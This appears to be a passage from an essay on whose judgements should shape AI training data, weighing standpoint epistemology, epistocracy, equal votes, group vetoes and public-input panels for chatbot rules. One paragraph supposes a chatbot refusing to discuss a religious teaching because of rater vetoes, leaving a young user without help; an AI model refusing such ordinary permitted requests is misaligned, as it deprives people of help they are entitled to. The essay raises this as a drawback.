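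In 1993 the philosopher Bat-Ami Bar On asked which marginal position has epistemic privilege once a theory recognises several kinds of oppression. Marx could point to one centre of power and one class excluded from it. But a straight Muslim man in Britain is not simply more or less marginal than a white gay man raised as an Anglican, because he is far from the centre in religion and close to it in sexuality, while the other man is in roughly the opposite position.

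One answer is to ask gay Muslims, who belong to both groups. They may well notice things that members of only one group miss, but an ordinary pool of labelers will include few of them, and they disagree with each other too. Some reject the scholars' interpretation, while others accept it and try to live by it. Looking for the person with the most marginal identities also assumes that each kind of oppression adds knowledge about the question at hand, and that assumption needs evidence in each case.

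A better reply is that epistemic privilege applies to particular questions. Muslims who have studied their religion are well placed to say whether the chatbot reported a teaching accurately. Gay people, especially those from religious families, are well placed to say how the answer will sound to a frightened 16-year-old. The answer can be both accurate and hurtful, so the two groups may not be contradicting each other. Coyne's main recommendation suits this case. He wants developers to split annotation into separate dimensions and use the appropriate kind of rater for each, instead of asking everyone for a single verdict.

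Separate ratings may also show how to improve the answer. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that raters who seem to disagree sometimes want compatible things. The chatbot could attribute the teaching to the scholars who hold it, mention that some Muslims read the texts differently, and avoid implying that the user has done something wrong. Many people in both groups might accept that answer. Fleisig and colleagues' system for predicting offence would help less here, since they acknowledge that it may not work well on texts that set groups against one another.

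Some of the conflict would remain. A believer may think it wrong for a chatbot to present the other reading as legitimate, and a gay rater may think it wrong to repeat the teaching without criticising it. They could understand each other's lives perfectly and still disagree. Giving raters more weight for what they know cannot settle this, because neither is missing a fact.

A developer can rule out some outcomes regardless of any vote. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, argues that developers should give priority to a "non-negotiable objective floor", and accepts that this would exclude many preferences people actually have. Such a floor might forbid the chatbot to encourage violence against gay people or Muslims, whatever the raters chose. This seems right for extreme cases. But a floor that both groups would accept would leave most of the disagreement about the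 scholars' teaching unresolved. If the developer expands the floor to resolve it, the people who write the floor will be making the decision.

### Standpoint epistocracy and equal votes

Some philosophers would also give people who know more about oppression a greater say in politics. In *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power*, Sophie Keeling introduces "standpoint epistocracy". Epistocracy means giving more political power to people who know more. Its best-known recent defender, Jason Brennan, would let people vote only if they passed a test, mainly on facts about politics and social science.

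Keeling accepts Brennan's main premise, that it is unjust to impose important decisions on people incompetently. Brennan gives the example of a jury that sleeps through a trial, which wrongs the defendant even if it happens to reach the right verdict. Keeling argues that ignorance of oppression is an especially serious kind of incompetence, because the resulting mistakes fall mainly on people who already have the least. Experienced politicians can correct some of the public's errors about economics, but they often share its ignorance of such things as how the police treat Black men. She would therefore give power to people who have achieved a marginalised group's standpoint, not to every member of such a group.

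She suggests starting with a "House of Epistocrats" that would work beside elected politicians and could veto their decisions. Its members would come largely from community groups, and the House would reassess them from time to time in case power had changed how they saw things. One of her examples is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Disabled campaigners demanded the law, helped to decide its contents and made sure it applied as widely as possible. An AI company could copy the idea by giving a council of such campaigners a veto over its rules on harmful content.

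The disability law shows that affected people can design good policy, but they did so through an ordinary legislature. Keeling presents the proposal tentatively, and her more modest claim is that it would be better than Brennan's version of epistocracy.

She also thinks that understanding oppression helps with nearly every area of policy, including government spending and immigration. Wylie's example suggests that it helps with fewer, since the factory workers knew how managers sped up a shift but not why the company had moved the factory. Keeling replies that the House could commission research from economists, and that marginalised people are more likely to recognise when they need such advice because they have had to learn how the dominant group thinks. That is a stronger reason to expect them to ask for advice than to expect them to judge it well when the economists disagree.

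The House would have to include people from many oppressed groups, so the dispute over the religious teaching would arise among its members. They would need a way to settle such disputes, and unless they could rank one another's understanding, they would probably give each member one vote.

Defenders of equal votes can grant that some people know more than others without concluding that those people have a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy". People who disagree about sexual ethics will usually also disagree about who understands it best, and gay and Muslim raters might nominate different experts. An equal vote lets them reach a decision without first agreeing on whose understanding counts. It also means that nobody needs the power to certify that a person has achieved a standpoint, a power Bright fears academics would abuse.

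But equal votes work badly for permanent minorities. If 2% of people use wheelchairs and most of the others have never thought about the word "inspiration", the wheelchair users will keep being outvoted. Coyne accepts that a developer may have reason to weight votes by group even when raters have authority rather than supplying evidence. The political theorist Iris Marion Young went further and suggested letting groups veto policies that directly affect them. Such protection is justified if others would otherwise decide everything for the group, whether or not the group knows more.

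But vetoes protect a group only against change. If gay and Muslim raters could each veto answers about the religious teaching, the chatbot might refuse to discuss it, and a young gay Muslim who wanted to understand his religion would get no help.

### Representative panels and public input

A court separates knowledge from the right to decide. Witnesses testify because they know something about the case, and jurors, who know nothing about it at first, decide after hearing them. A developer could settle a disputed rule in the same way, by having a panel drawn at random from the public decide after hearing from people the rule would affect. Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher who defends government by lottery, proposes that randomly chosen citizens learn about an issue at length before they decide. Keeling could accept a version of this if the panel learned about oppression and had extra members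 from marginalised groups.

A random panel of 1,000 people would include about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Those 20 could explain the group's concerns to the other members, but they are far too few to win a vote without persuading others. Their influence therefore depends heavily on whether the panel talks before it votes. If the members only fill in a survey, the 20 will have no more influence than they would in a large pool of raters.

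In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. One principle favoured answers that are understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and Anthropic's own list had no close equivalent. An equal vote can therefore protect a minority when the majority cares about it. But the principle doesn't settle whether "an inspiration to us all" is understanding or patronising, and most of the voters probably had little experience to help them judge.

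In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed some passages of the document. The company chose which changes to make, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority.

Representative data can also improve ordinary training. The Community Alignment dataset, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons of AI answers by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In a related study of 15,000 people in these countries, the researchers found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Recruiting more varied people does little good if the answers they compare all express much the same values, so the researchers generated more varied answers.

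No rule for combining votes can select an output that raters weren't offered. If a chatbot offers two welcome messages and both call the new colleague an inspiration, a wheelchair user who wants a message without that praise can't get one, whether she has a tenth of the vote or all of it.
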